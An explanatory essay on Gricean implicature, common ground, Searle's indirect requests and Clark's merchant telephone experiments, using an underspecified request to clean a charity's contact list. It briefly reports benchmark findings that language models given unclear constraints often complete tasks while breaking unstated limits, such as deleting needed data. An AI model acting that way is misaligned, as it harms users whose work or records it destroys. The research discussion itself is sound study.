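# Gricean implicature and common ground as the human standard for how AI reads requests

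## What a request leaves unsaid

A request is an utterance, in any grammatical form, by which a speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. Philosophers and linguists study requests within pragmatics, the study of what people communicate and do by speaking on particular occasions, as opposed to what their words mean in general. Speakers usually leave out much of what they want, and hearers mostly fill it in correctly without noticing. People now also make requests to language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, and tend to word them much as they would for a colleague.

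Take Ana, who runs a charity's mailings. She writes: "Clean up the contact list before Friday's mailing." At least three readings fit, a reading being one candidate interpretation of a request, that is, a particular action, with its limits, that the speaker may have wanted:

- F: tidy the formatting, such as stray capitals and postcodes in the wrong column.
- D: remove duplicates, so that nobody gets the mailing twice.
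- X: delete contacts who have stopped responding.

A request like Ana's, whose words alone fit several different actions, is underspecified. Her colleague Ben settles on D almost immediately because he remembers that the last mailing reached many people twice. A language model with access to the file has no such memory. If it opens the file, it may well find odd capitals, repeated names and people who last replied years ago. It would then have something to fix under each reading, but still not know which problem bothers Ana. Doing all three isn't safe either, because if she wanted only D, X would remove supporters she meant to write to on Friday.

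### Four kinds of gap

A request can leave at least three things open besides which action Ana wants. It helps to distinguish all of these because each requires different information to fill in.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a speaker is making a request at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A hearer can understand these words without knowing their force, the kind of act the speaker performs in uttering them. If Ana had written "The contact list is a mess", Ben would have had to decide whether she was complaining or asking him to do something about it. But she used an imperative, and Sadock's *Speech Acts* notes that grammatical form can be quite directly tied to the act, with requests in the imperative as an example. Her message therefore leaves little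 doubt that she is making a request.

A request can also leave open what its words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) points out that "She did it" makes little sense until speaker and hearer have settled who "she" is and what "it" was. Similarly, "the contact list" is unclear if the charity keeps one list of donors and another of volunteers. The wording itself can also be ambiguous. In *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), the philosophers of language Bach and Harnish use the sentence "I had the book stolen", which could come from the victim of a theft or from the person who arranged the theft.

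The choice among F, D and X is a different kind of gap, because it remains open after everyone agrees that Ana made a request and on which file she meant.

Finally, requests leave out limits that the speaker takes for granted. Ana does not write "keep a backup" or "do not send anything to these people", and she would be surprised to learn that she needed to. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space", which tacitly excludes active projects and files without backups. A hearer who deletes the largest old files follows the request literally but may destroy irreplaceable work. Unstated limits are easier to miss than an unclear choice of action, because a hearer who is unsure whether to do D or X can notice the uncertainty, while nothing in the wording shows that a limit is missing.

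Some evidence suggests that these gaps cause different failures in current models. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote full specifications for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Their "goal" corresponds roughly to which action the user wants and their "constraints" to the limits; "context" covers what the words refer to, along with practical matters such as where to submit the result. They didn't test doubt about whether the user is making a request, since every item reaches the model as a task. They ran five models: two from DeepSeek's V4 line, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 line, and GLM-5.3. With unclear goals, the models completed a share of tasks 57.2 percentage points lower than with full specifications. With unclear constraints, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that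 kept to the task's limits fell by 73.0 points, so the models mostly finished the tasks but often in ways the full specification ruled out.

Part of the drop in that second figure may come from limits that no reader, human or machine, could have guessed, because the scoring holds models to the limits in the full specification even in versions that never mention them. The result still supports the narrower point that finishing a task is poor evidence of having respected its unstated limits.

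### Saying, meaning and complying

Ana says less than she wants Ben to understand. The distinction between what is said and what the speaker means goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who lectured on it at Harvard in 1967. What is said is the content that the conventional meaning of the words fixes once the hearer has settled references and ambiguities. By that measure, Ana says only that Ben is to clean up a certain file before a certain mailing. Speaker's meaning is what the speaker intends the hearer to recognise, including what she does not say; here, that Ben is to remove the duplicates. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* calls the difference between what words mean and what a speaker means by them perhaps the most basic distinction in pragmatics.

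"Clean up" seems more general than ambiguous. It covers F, D and X in the way that "vehicle" covers cars and vans, so on the narrower definition the choice among them belongs to speaker's meaning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) includes making vague expressions precise among the processes that yield what is said, so someone could argue that Ben is making "clean up" precise and that D is part of what Ana says. The same entry reports that later work has increasingly undermined the idea of a clear line between what is said and what is meant. Either way, Ben has to work out which of the three Ana means, because the dictionary definition of "clean up" doesn't settle it.

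A conversational implicature is something a speaker means but doesn't say, which the hearer can work out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. For example, someone answers a lunch invitation with "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for," and the other person gathers that she isn't coming. Common ground is information that each person in a conversation treats as shared and takes the others to treat as shared. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) includes the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people believe they share.

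Bach and Harnish describe four steps by which a hearer gets from words to act. Ben hears Ana utter the sentence, concludes that she means such-and-such by it, works out from that what she is saying, and then works out what she is doing in saying it, which here is making a request. After the first step, he relies on beliefs that he and Ana share and take each other to share. Doubts about which list she means arise at the third step, and doubts about force at the fourth. But if Ana is speaking literally, the steps end at "Ana is requesting that Ben clean up the list", which doesn't rule out F, D or X. Bach and Harnish acknowledge that their scheme also cannot predict which shared beliefs come into play, and so cannot predict exactly how a given hearer will take a given utterance. This is the hard part for Ana's message, because Ben's reading depends on whether the double mailing comes to mind.

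Ben can understand Ana's request without agreeing to it. On Bach and Harnish's account, Ana makes a request if she intends Ben to take her utterance as a reason to think that she wants him to do something and that she intends him to do it because she wants it. The communication succeeds once Ben recognises that intention. His doing what she asks is, in their phrase, "more than just communication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts makes a parallel point about urging and persuading. I can urge you to shut the door by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but I can't persuade you to shut it just by saying "I persuade you".

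So Ben may understand that Ana wants the duplicates removed and still decline, perhaps because the list is not his to edit. Conversely, a script that removes repeated rows from every file it opens would give Ana exactly what she wanted without understanding her.

This matters when people judge models by their results. A model that leaves the list untouched may have missed the point, or it may have identified D as the likely reading and held back because it lacked permission. It may also have stopped to ask a clarification question, which is a question about which reading the speaker meant, put before acting. Huang and colleagues allow for some of this by scoring completion of the task separately from respect for its limits and by recording requests for clarification. (They call respect for limits "compliance", a different sense of the word from agreeing to do what someone asks.)

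### What a language model has before it

When a language model reads Ana's request, it works from a body of text and what it learned in training. The text contains her message and any earlier messages that the surrounding software passes along. It usually also contains standing instructions from whoever set up the system and descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as one for opening files. When the model uses a tool, the result is added to the text. Huang and colleagues use the term "harness" for the software that assembles this text and manages the use of tools. In their runs, the same change of harness could raise one model's success and lower another's.

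The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pragmatics lists several sorts of facts that a human hearer draws on, including who is speaking, when and where; what the speaker intends; what beliefs the parties share and what they have been talking about; and which social institutions are in play. Ben knows much of this, including who Ana is and what day it is, because he works in the same office. But a model can work out that today is Wednesday, and how long it has until Friday, only if the harness supplies the date or a tool can fetch it.

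The model's training text contains plenty about how offices tidy lists and why charities dislike sending the same letter twice, and from that alone the model could guess that someone in Ana's position probably wants D. It may also be able to find out more. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed their scenarios so that a model could discover the unstated requirements by exploring its surroundings, for example by checking whether a backup exists before it deletes anything. If a donor's complaint about the double mailing is in a mailbox that the model can search, the model can find the fact that guided Ben, but it still has to look and to recognize that the complaint is relevant to a request that never mentions it.

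### Three claims behind "the human standard"

Strictly, the human standard is the proposal that AI systems should read a request as a competent person in their place would. In discussion, though, the phrase can refer to any of three claims.

- The descriptive claim: people in fact read requests this way, by drawing on shared context and on the expectation that speakers cooperate.
- The measurement claim: researchers should measure models against human readers.
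- The normative claim: models ought to read requests as people do.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The descriptive claim needs observations of people, which the classic theories do not provide by themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice showed how speakers and hearers could reason "in principle if not in fact". Bach and Harnish call their account primarily analytical and concede that they cannot demonstrate that people do what it requires. According to the same encyclopedia's entry on pragmatics, scholars still discuss whether Grice's maxims, his specific expectations about how cooperative people talk, are normative or descriptive.

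*Implicit Intelligence* illustrates the measurement claim. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter compared models with human expectations about what a user would want, and kept only scenarios on which all reviewers, including two independent experts, agreed. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. This figure does not estimate how often models misread ordinary requests, because the researchers also kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. A score of 100% would show that a model's actions matched what the reviewers expected, which would be worth knowing. It would not show whether people form those expectations by reasoning about cooperation or by habit, or whether matching people is the right aim. Ana might prefer a program that asks before it changes the list, even if she would find the same question tiresome from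 Ben.

The normative claim does not follow from facts about Ben either. Even if experiments showed that hearers in his position choose D at once, Ben does so because he remembers the last mailing, and the model has no memory of it. The competent human "in its place" is therefore someone without that memory, perhaps a temporary worker on her first morning who has Ana's message and the file but doesn't know what went wrong last time. She might well ask instead of choosing D at once.

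## Grice's account of how hearers work out what is meant

Ben and the temporary worker read the same words from Ana, but only Ben can infer D from them. Grice's account of conversation tries to spell out the reasoning that would justify such an inference. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the published form of one of his Harvard lectures, starts from a dispute about logic. Philosophers on both sides assumed that words such as "and", "or" and "some" differ in meaning from the corresponding logical symbols, and they disagreed about whether this was a defect in ordinary language. Grice thought the assumption was largely mistaken and that both sides had paid too little attention to the conditions that govern conversation, whatever its subject.

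Grice's opening example is a conversation about a friend who now works in a bank. Asked how the friend is getting on, the speaker replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the remark about prison, the speaker says only that the friend hasn't been there, but suggests something more, perhaps that the friend is likely to give in to temptation. Grice introduced the verb "implicate" for suggesting something in this way without saying it.

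### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Conversations are not usually strings of disconnected remarks. Grice describes them as joint efforts, at least to some degree, in which each party recognises a common purpose or an accepted direction. His cooperative principle is that people should contribute whatever that purpose or direction requires at the point the conversation has reached. Under it he places more specific maxims in four categories, whose names he borrows from Kant:

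- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice considered the list unfinished. He suspected that the second half of Quantity was redundant, because anyone who says too much is probably also saying something irrelevant, and he found it "exceedingly difficult" to settle what counts as relevant. He also gave the maxims different weights, since people mind a falsehood more than a long-winded answer. He acknowledged other maxims, such as "Be polite", that could produce a different kind of implicature.

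The linguist Laurence Horn, in his chapter of Horn and Ward's *The Handbook of Pragmatics* (2004), argues that the maxims are closer to default settings. Speaker and hearer each presume that the other is following them, which allows a hearer to treat an apparent lapse as a hint. Horn is replying to critics who have mocked the maxims as advice on good conduct, which they resemble.

Grice admits that he worded the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible. He calls this too narrow and says the scheme must also cover influencing or directing what other people do. Ana's message falls into this second category, since she gives Ben little information.

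Grice illustrates his maxims with analogies from practical work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar doesn't expect salt, and one who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick spoon made of rubber. While she is mixing ingredients, she has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though she may need the cloth later. She also expects her helper to make clear what he is contributing and to do it promptly.

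All of these concern what the helper does, so the maxims apply to Ben in two ways. He relies on Ana to follow them when he reads her message, and she can judge his work on the list by the same standards. Removing only half the duplicates would be like handing her two screws when she needs four, and carrying out F, D and X together would be like handing her six. Hiding the repeated rows would be like giving her salt instead of sugar, because the file would look tidy but people would still get two letters. Redesigning the whole file might be useful next month but wouldn't help with Friday. He should also tell Ana what he removed before the mailing goes out.

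### From what is said to what is meant

Grice states three conditions for a conversational implicature. Suppose that a speaker says one thing, *p*, and thereby implicates another, *q*. The implicature is conversational if:

1. the hearer may presume that she is observing the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle;
2. her saying *p* fits that presumption only if she thinks that *q*;
3. she thinks that the hearer is able to see that condition 2 holds, and expects him to think that she thinks so.

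The hearer may grasp *q* intuitively, but Grice insists that *q* is a conversational implicature only if an argument can replace the intuition. To construct that argument, the hearer can draw on five kinds of data: the words' conventional meanings and references; the cooperative principle and its maxims; the context of the utterance; other background knowledge; and the fact, or supposed fact, that both parties have access to all of this and know or assume that they do.

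Grice's petrol example illustrates this reasoning. A is standing beside a car that has plainly broken down and says, "I am out of petrol." B replies, "There is a garage round the corner." A has no reason to think B is being uncooperative, and B's remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that the garage was open, or at least might be, and had petrol to sell. B can expect A to see this, and has done nothing to stop A from thinking that the garage is open. A can therefore conclude that B intends A to think so, or is at least willing to let A think so, and has implicated that the garage is open.

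Before Ben can reason about Ana's message in the same way, the pattern needs one adjustment, because it begins "He has said that *p*" and Ana has issued an instruction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, the philosopher Wayne Davis points out that, as Grice defined the term, people implicate things only by saying that something is the case. What they convey by questions and imperatives is similar in many ways but falls outside the definition. Others have been less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, Braun (2011) extends the word to what people mean by asking a question or giving an order. Grice himself, on the reading in Neale (1992), *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, allowed that a speaker who uses an imperative says something, whose content is systematically related to that of the matching statement.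 With that licence, Ben's reasoning would go like this:

1. Ana has told me to clean up the contact list before Friday's mailing.
2. I have no reason to think that she isn't being cooperative.
3. She would not be cooperating unless she thought I could tell what needed cleaning up, and it must be something that matters for the mailing. Last time many people got two letters. So she must want the duplicates removed.
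4. She knows that I remember the last mailing, and that I can see why her request would bring it to mind.
5. She has done nothing to stop me from thinking of the duplicates, such as mentioning that someone else is dealing with them.
6. So she intends me to think that she wants the duplicates removed, or is at least willing to let me think so.
7. Therefore that is what she has implicated.

The third step is weaker than its counterpart in the petrol example, where B's remark would be useless to A if B knew that the garage was shut. Ana's message would still be sensible even if she wanted the stray capitals fixed. Cooperation requires only that she has some fault in mind and thinks Ben can identify it, so he relies on his memory of the double mailing to work out which fault she means.

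That memory helps only if Ana shares it. Suppose all the complaints about double letters came to Ben and he never passed them on. The fourth step is then false, although the rest of his reasoning looks the same to him. Neale stresses that a speaker conversationally implicates only what she intends to convey, so a hearer can follow the whole pattern and still infer something she did not implicate.

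Grice had considered a request of this kind in his 1957 article "Meaning", long before the lectures. In a passage Neale quotes, a man at a fire calls for a "pump" and plainly doesn't want a bicycle pump. His obvious purpose makes clear which pump he means, because only one sort is any use against a fire. Getting a mailing out on Friday is also an obvious purpose, but F and D both serve it, and X might too.

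### When speakers depart from the maxims

B breaks no maxim when he mentions the garage, and Ana need not have broken one either. But speakers often fail to fulfil a maxim, and Grice distinguishes several ways they do so. A speaker may quietly violate a maxim, and so be liable to mislead. Or he may openly opt out, for example by saying that his lips are sealed.

Sometimes two maxims clash. A is planning a holiday in France with B and asks where their friend C lives, hoping to visit. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows this is less than A needs. A can explain the answer by supposing that B could say more only by guessing, which would break the maxim about evidence. B therefore implicates that he does not know which town C lives in. Ana may be vague for the same reason. Perhaps a trustee of the charity told her that the list was a mess, and she has no idea what is wrong with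 it. Her request would then mean "find out what is wrong and fix it", which is different from F, D and X.

Finally, a speaker may flout a maxim by failing to fulfil it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. Grice's example is a teacher's reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher must know more than this about his own pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more. If he wished to be unhelpful, he could have not written at all. So he must be trying to convey something he is reluctant to write down, which is that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

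### Cancellation and indeterminacy

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradicting herself, because it depends on the presumption that she is cooperating in the usual way. In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann has the passer-by add that the garage is closed at this time of day. This makes the first remark less helpful but doesn't contradict it, whereas "John is a bachelor, but he is married" is a contradiction. Ana could likewise write, "Clean up the contact list before Friday's mailing, but leave the duplicates, because Tom is merging those tonight." Her instruction would be coherent, which suggests that removing duplicates was never part of what "clean up" means. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the last mailing had gone astray because of wrong postcodes, Ben would have arrived at F from the same words.

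The cancelability test has exceptions. A woman asked whether she or her husband is "65 or older or blind" may answer, "I am 67." She implicates that the answer is yes, but her words also entail it, so she cannot cancel it. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, cautions that none of the typical properties of implicatures, including cancelability, is a fail-safe test.

Cancellation can also come too late when the utterance is a request. Ana can correct a mistaken impression at any time, but if she writes "not the duplicates" an hour after Ben has deleted them, her correction does not restore them.

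Indeterminacy is the last feature on Grice's list, and it causes more trouble for requests than for statements. A hearer works out an implicature by finding what they must suppose to keep believing that the speaker is cooperating. Often several suppositions would do. Grice holds that the implicatum (what is implicated) is then a disjunction, meaning one or another of these suppositions, and that the list may be open-ended. The remark about prison might mean that the friend is easily tempted, that his colleagues are treacherous, or something similar.

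A hearer can usually leave such an implicatum unresolved. He can take the remark as a general hint that something is not quite right at the bank and carry on talking. But Ben cannot carry out "F or D or X or something of the sort". When he edits the file, he will either delete the people who have stopped responding or leave them in. He could do both F and D, but that is also a definite action, and he would need some reason to think Ana wanted both.

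The list of explanations can be open in two ways, which Grice's brief remarks do not distinguish and which Ana's message does not reveal. She may have a definite wish that Ben can't identify, in which case he can be plainly wrong. Or she may have only a feeling that the list she wants tidied should be in better shape by Friday. Ben then does not misread her if he picks any sensible kind of tidying, because she has left the choice to him.

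### Horn's two principles

Later linguists tried to simplify the scheme. Horn kept Quality and reduced the remaining maxims to two opposing principles, each of which holds only as far as the other allows. The Q-principle is "Say as much as you can", and the R-principle is "Say no more than you must".

The Q-principle lets a hearer rule out what the speaker would have spelled out. "He entered a house" suggests that the house was not his own, because otherwise the speaker would normally have said so. "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own, because the R-principle lets a hearer assume the usual case. Both examples go back to Grice, who noticed that "a" or "an" can support opposite inferences.

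The two principles can lead to opposite conclusions about X. By the Q-principle, if Ana had wanted Ben to delete everyone who has stopped responding, she would have said so, since those words were available and far more informative than "clean up". So she doesn't want X. But if this charity drops unresponsive contacts before every mailing, X is part of the usual clean-up. By the R-principle, Ana then had no need to mention it, so her silence counts in favour of X.

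Linguists have proposed ranking the principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Levinson puts Q ahead of his own version of R, while Yan Huang generally puts R first until a contrasting form of words makes Q apply. Davis objects that Levinson's order makes the finger example hard to explain, and that Huang's does the same for the house example. Either order would give Ben an answer about X in Ana's request, but he would want to know why that order was right for this message. He seems more likely to learn that from the office's usual practice than from a general ranking.

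### Do the maxims predict what a speaker implicates?

Davis objects more broadly that the pattern of derivation yields false results as readily as true ones. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" often implicates that not all athletes do. The standard explanation is that "all" would have been more informative, so by Quantity a cooperative speaker who avoids it must think that it doesn't hold. But "several athletes smoke" and "13% of athletes smoke" would also have been more informative, and people who say "some" rarely mean to deny those. Davis thinks the argument, which has the same form in each case, seems convincing for "all" only because we already know what speakers mean.

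The pattern also does not settle which kind of conclusion to draw. Grice concluded from the vague answer about the South of France that the speaker did not know the town. By the same reasoning, someone who says "some athletes smoke" should implicate that she doesn't know whether all of them do. Speakers sometimes do mean this, but a hearer cannot work out when from the maxims alone.

The same objection applies to Ana's message. By the reasoning that excluded X, Ben could exclude D, since Ana could just as easily have written "remove the duplicates". He could then exclude F as well, which would leave him nothing to do. He could also explain in several ways why she did not mention duplicates. She may have thought it obvious that she meant them, or she may not know what is wrong with the list. If Ben let the duplicates through last time, she may be avoiding the word out of tact. She is being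 cooperative under each explanation, but they do not all lead to D.

Even Neale, who is sympathetic to Grice, observes that *q* appears at the third step of the pattern with no procedure for finding it. He thinks Grice may fall short of his own standard here, because Grice wrote in 1981 that the final test for a conversational implicature was a derivation of it, and objected to "any kind of sloppy use" of the idea.

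Griceans reply that the objection misunderstands what the maxims are for. Blome-Tillmann argues that Grice offered them as rules of thumb for reconstructing, after the fact, an interpretation that people reach by intuition. On this view, any conversational implicature must be derivable, but Grice never claimed that the maxims would generate the right one. Allott likewise contrasts Grice's aim with that of later linguists, who have tried to model how hearers actually derive implicatures. Blome-Tillmann concedes in a footnote that, read this way, the theory is less attractive to linguists and psychologists because it neither predicts nor explains implicatures.

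Davis rejects even the reduced claim, saying that a criterion that always lets in false cases is not useful. That seems too harsh from the standpoint of someone carrying out a request, because the pattern does rule out some readings. If Ben wondered whether Ana wanted the list translated into French, he could find no supposition connecting this with Friday's mailing, and he could drop the idea. But F, D and X all pass the test, so Ben needs something besides the maxims to choose among them.

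One proposal relaxes the second condition, so that the speaker need only be likely to think that *q*. The hearer would then look for the best explanation of her words. This fits Ben's case, because the double mailing makes D a better explanation than F without making it the only possible one. Davis answers that a speaker can implicate something even when the evidence makes it no more likely than the alternatives. He is right that people sometimes mean things that nobody could have guessed, but the relaxed condition is still an improvement for a hearer who has to act, because he can only go by the evidence he has.

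Davis's own account relies on convention, by which he means common practices that people continue because others have followed them before. Hearers interpret new remarks by knowing the forms that speakers commonly use. If people in Ana's office have for years used "clean up the list" to mean removing duplicates, Ben can rely on that precedent without deriving the meaning. He would need to derive it, or get some other help, the first time anyone used the phrase.

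### Why people would follow the maxims

A hearer working out an implicature always starts by presuming that the speaker is cooperating, so it matters what entitles the hearer to presume this. Grice considered three answers and was not satisfied with any of them.

Grice's first explanation for why people talk cooperatively is habit, an answer he called dull but adequate at a certain level. People learn to talk this way as children, and breaking the habit would take effort. He remarks that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. But he also wanted to show that the practice was reasonable and that people should not abandon it.

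For a time Grice was attracted by the idea that conversation is a quasi-contract. A driver whose car has broken down may hope that a passer-by will help. Once the passer-by is working on the engine with him, the driver expects much more of him. They now share an immediate aim, even if each secretly plans to drive off and leave the other behind. Their contributions have to fit together, and neither may stop without the other's agreement. Conversation is often like this, and so is Ana and Ben's work on the mailing. Grice gave up the idea as a general account because it fits quarrels and letter-writing badly, and because a speaker who is irrelevant or obscure seems to let himself down more than his audience.

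Some critics doubt that the presumption is safe. Davis imagines a defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of a robbery and answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implicates that he was not in the bank, perhaps to mislead the jury. The prosecutor would be foolish to assume that he shares the court's aim of finding the truth, yet she understands what he is suggesting. So a hearer can recognise an implicature without believing that the speaker is cooperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice gives his account a narrower scope, treating the maxims as what rational people would follow when they know they are talking to reach a shared goal. Ana and Ben meet that description, at least for the mailing.

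Grice hoped to show that it is reasonable to follow the cooperative principle and the maxims. On this view, anyone who cares about the central goals of conversation, such as giving and receiving information or influencing other people, has an interest in taking part in worthwhile exchanges, and exchanges are worthwhile only if people generally follow the principle and the maxims. He was uncertain whether anyone could establish this conclusion, and fairly sure that he could not until he better understood what relevance is and when a conversation requires it.

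## How people understand and answer indirect requests

Ana used an imperative, so Ben had no reason to doubt that she was making a request. She could just as naturally have written "Can you clean up the contact list before Friday's mailing?" Taken literally, this is a question about Ben's abilities, and "Yes, I can" answers it completely. But if Ben sent that reply and then did nothing, Ana would think he had missed the point or was being difficult. Her question is an indirect request, which is a request made through another kind of speech act. Ben now has to recognise that she is requesting something and also work out what she wants done.

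### Searle's conditions and the salt

The philosopher John Searle published the classic account in 1975. His chapter, which appeared online as *Indirect speech acts* (2012), starts from the simplest case, in which a speaker means exactly what she says, and contrasts it with hints, irony and metaphor. To explain requests, Searle used the conditions that an utterance must meet to be a proper request. *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), a set of university teaching notes, lists four:

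- Preparatory condition: the hearer is able to do the act.
- Sincerity condition: the speaker wants the hearer to do it.
- Propositional content condition: the speaker predicates a future act of the hearer, as in "you will do it".
- Essential condition: the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

A speaker can make a request by asking about one of the first three conditions or by stating that it holds. "Can you clean up the list?" asks about the preparatory condition, "I would like you to clean up the list" states the sincerity condition, and "You will clean up the list" expresses the propositional content condition. The essential condition defines what a request is, so Ana has no separate fact to mention. She can also give a reason for acting. "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window, but Searle saw that such remarks, unlike "can you" and "will you" requests,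 do not share a general form (Ruytenbeek, *Indirectness*, 2024).

Some questions about the conditions for a request don't work as indirect requests. "Do I want you to pass the salt?" asks about the sincerity condition, that the speaker wants the thing done, but nobody would use it to get the salt. *Speech Acts and Goal Directed Dialogue*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that an indirect act has to start from a direct act that works, and this question doesn't work as a direct question, presumably because people rarely need to ask others what they themselves want.

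The same notes condense Searle's explanation of "Can you pass the salt?" into nine steps. The hearer reasons roughly as follows:

1. X has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. I am able to pass it.
3. X must already know this.
4. So X must have some further motive for asking.
5. Being able to pass the salt is a condition for actually passing it.
6. X has a plan that involves my passing it.
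7. If I pass it, X will have the salt.
8. Having the salt is X's goal.
9. So X is requesting that I pass it.

The fourth step relies on Grice's presumption that speakers cooperate, since a cooperative speaker would have no reason to ask what she already knows. The later steps are about X's plans. The lecture notes object that by the seventh step the hearer already understands that X wants the salt, and they question what he gains by then classifying the utterance as a request.

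One thing he gains is knowing what response the speaker expects. In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, Allen and Perrault imagine a traveller asking a railway clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Suppose the clerk can't tell her the time. If she asked only a yes/no question, he can just answer it, but if she was requesting the departure time, he has to explain why he isn't giving it. Similarly, if Ben can't edit the list, "No" would answer Ana's literal question, but she would expect a reason.

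According to Ruytenbeek, Searle offered these steps as a possible rational reconstruction, not as a psychological theory of how people at dinner think. Grice's defenders say much the same about Grice's account. Researchers have to observe hearers to find out what they actually do.

### Clark's telephone calls

For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark had an assistant telephone 950 merchants around San Francisco. She said "Hi", made a single request in one of several wordings, and wrote down the reply word for word. She called each merchant only once, and the merchants didn't know they were in an experiment. They could answer only the literal question ("Yes"), answer it and add the requested information ("Yes, we close at six"), or give only the information ("Six").

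The table shows the percentage of merchants who gave each kind of reply in three of the five experiments. Rows add up to less than 100 where some replies fit none of these kinds.

| Wording | Literal answer only | Both | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Closing time (30 shops per wording)* | | | |
| What time do you close tonight? | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0 | 0 | 97 |
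| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 0 | 23 | 70 |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13 | 57 | 27 |
| *Savings interest (50 bank clerks per wording)* | | | |
| Can you please tell me what the interest is? | 0 | 8 | 92 |
| Can you tell me what the interest is? | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Are you able to tell me what the interest is? | 4 | 30 | 64 |
| *Price of whiskey (100 liquor merchants per wording)* | | | |
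| Could you tell me the price? | 0 | 15 | 77 |
| Do you have a price? | 2 | 37 | 49 |
| Does a fifth cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 22 | 31 | 46 |

Merchants treated "Could you tell me what time you close?" exactly like the direct question. "Can you" and "are you able to" have almost the same literal meaning, but about twice as many merchants answered the literal question when the caller used "are you able to", the less common form. Of the seven merchants who answered "Would you mind" literally, six said yes, which literally means that they did mind, and then told the caller the closing time anyway. Clark thinks they were answering "Will you tell me?" instead.

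He explains the replies by supposing that a hearer estimates both how likely it is that the speaker seriously wants an answer to the literal question and how likely it is that she is also making the indirect request. Suppose someone asks, "Can you tell me the square root of ten?" If the hearer has been reading out square roots from a table, the question about his ability is a formality. But if he is sitting in an armchair with a newspaper, the speaker may well wonder whether he can, and he would naturally answer, "Yes, it's 3.16."

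In the remaining two experiments, Clark tested whether merchants also consider why the caller is asking. Before asking whether a bottle of whiskey cost more than $5, the caller told some liquor merchants "I want to buy some bourbon" and others "I've got $5 to spend." The share who answered the literal question, with or without adding the price, was 48% with the first opening and 66% with the second, since a caller with only $5 has a use for a yes or no.

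In the other experiment, a caller asked restaurants about credit cards. Among restaurants that could truthfully say yes, only 6% of those asked "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" also listed the cards they took. When she asked "Do you accept credit cards?", 54% gave a list, and when she asked about "any kinds of credit cards", 89% did. Clark argues that restaurateurs inferred from her wording which cards she probably held. Someone who names one card probably has that card and perhaps one other, so a yes is enough. Someone who asks about "any kinds" probably has several but not all of them, so she needs the list. Of the restaurants that took no cards, 38% responded to the two general wordings by mentioning that they accepted personal cheques, which addressed her purpose in asking.

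From these results, Clark identifies six sources of information. Four are in the utterance: whether the speaker uses a conventional means of requesting (such as asking about ability), whether she words it in the usual way, whether she adds a marker such as "please", and how fully she specifies what she wants done. The other two come from the situation: how obvious the answer to the literal question is, and what plans and goals the hearer attributes to the speaker.

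The evidence for these factors is uneven. Comparing "can you" with "are you able to" isolates the effect of the usual wording fairly well, and the credit-card calls are good evidence for the role of plans. But the difference that "please" made was too small to rule out chance. Clark also concedes that conventional means tend to occur with full wording and obvious answers, so his experiments could not separate the effect of the means from the effects of the other two. A literal "yes" also doesn't always show that the hearer took the question seriously. When students stopped other students on the Stanford campus and asked "Could you tell me the time?", about 47% of the replies included an answer to the literal question, which Clark attributes to face-to-face politeness.

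If Ana writes "Can you clean up the contact list?", Ben can be almost certain from the first four sources that she is making a request, but he needs the sixth to choose among F, D and X. The restaurateurs used their guesses about the caller's purpose to decide how much to tell her, and Ben can use what he knows about Friday's mailing in the same way.

### Do hearers work out the literal question first?

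Searle's derivation begins with the literal question, and psychologists based a prediction on this order. If hearers first work out the literal meaning and look for another only after rejecting it as unsuitable, indirect requests should take longer to understand than the same words used literally.

In 1979 Raymond Gibbs tested this prediction in an experiment that Ruytenbeek describes. Participants read a sentence such as "Must you open the window?", either alone or at the end of a short story, and then judged whether a second sentence correctly paraphrased it. "Need you open the window?" paraphrases the literal question, while "Do not open the window" paraphrases the request. Participants judged the literal paraphrase faster without a story, but the request paraphrase faster after a suitable one. Later experiments with other methods and forms of request supported the finding that a suitable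 context removes the expected delay.

This is evidence against the idea that people always work out the literal meaning first. It doesn't show that they ignore the literal meaning, because they could work out both meanings at once without taking longer.

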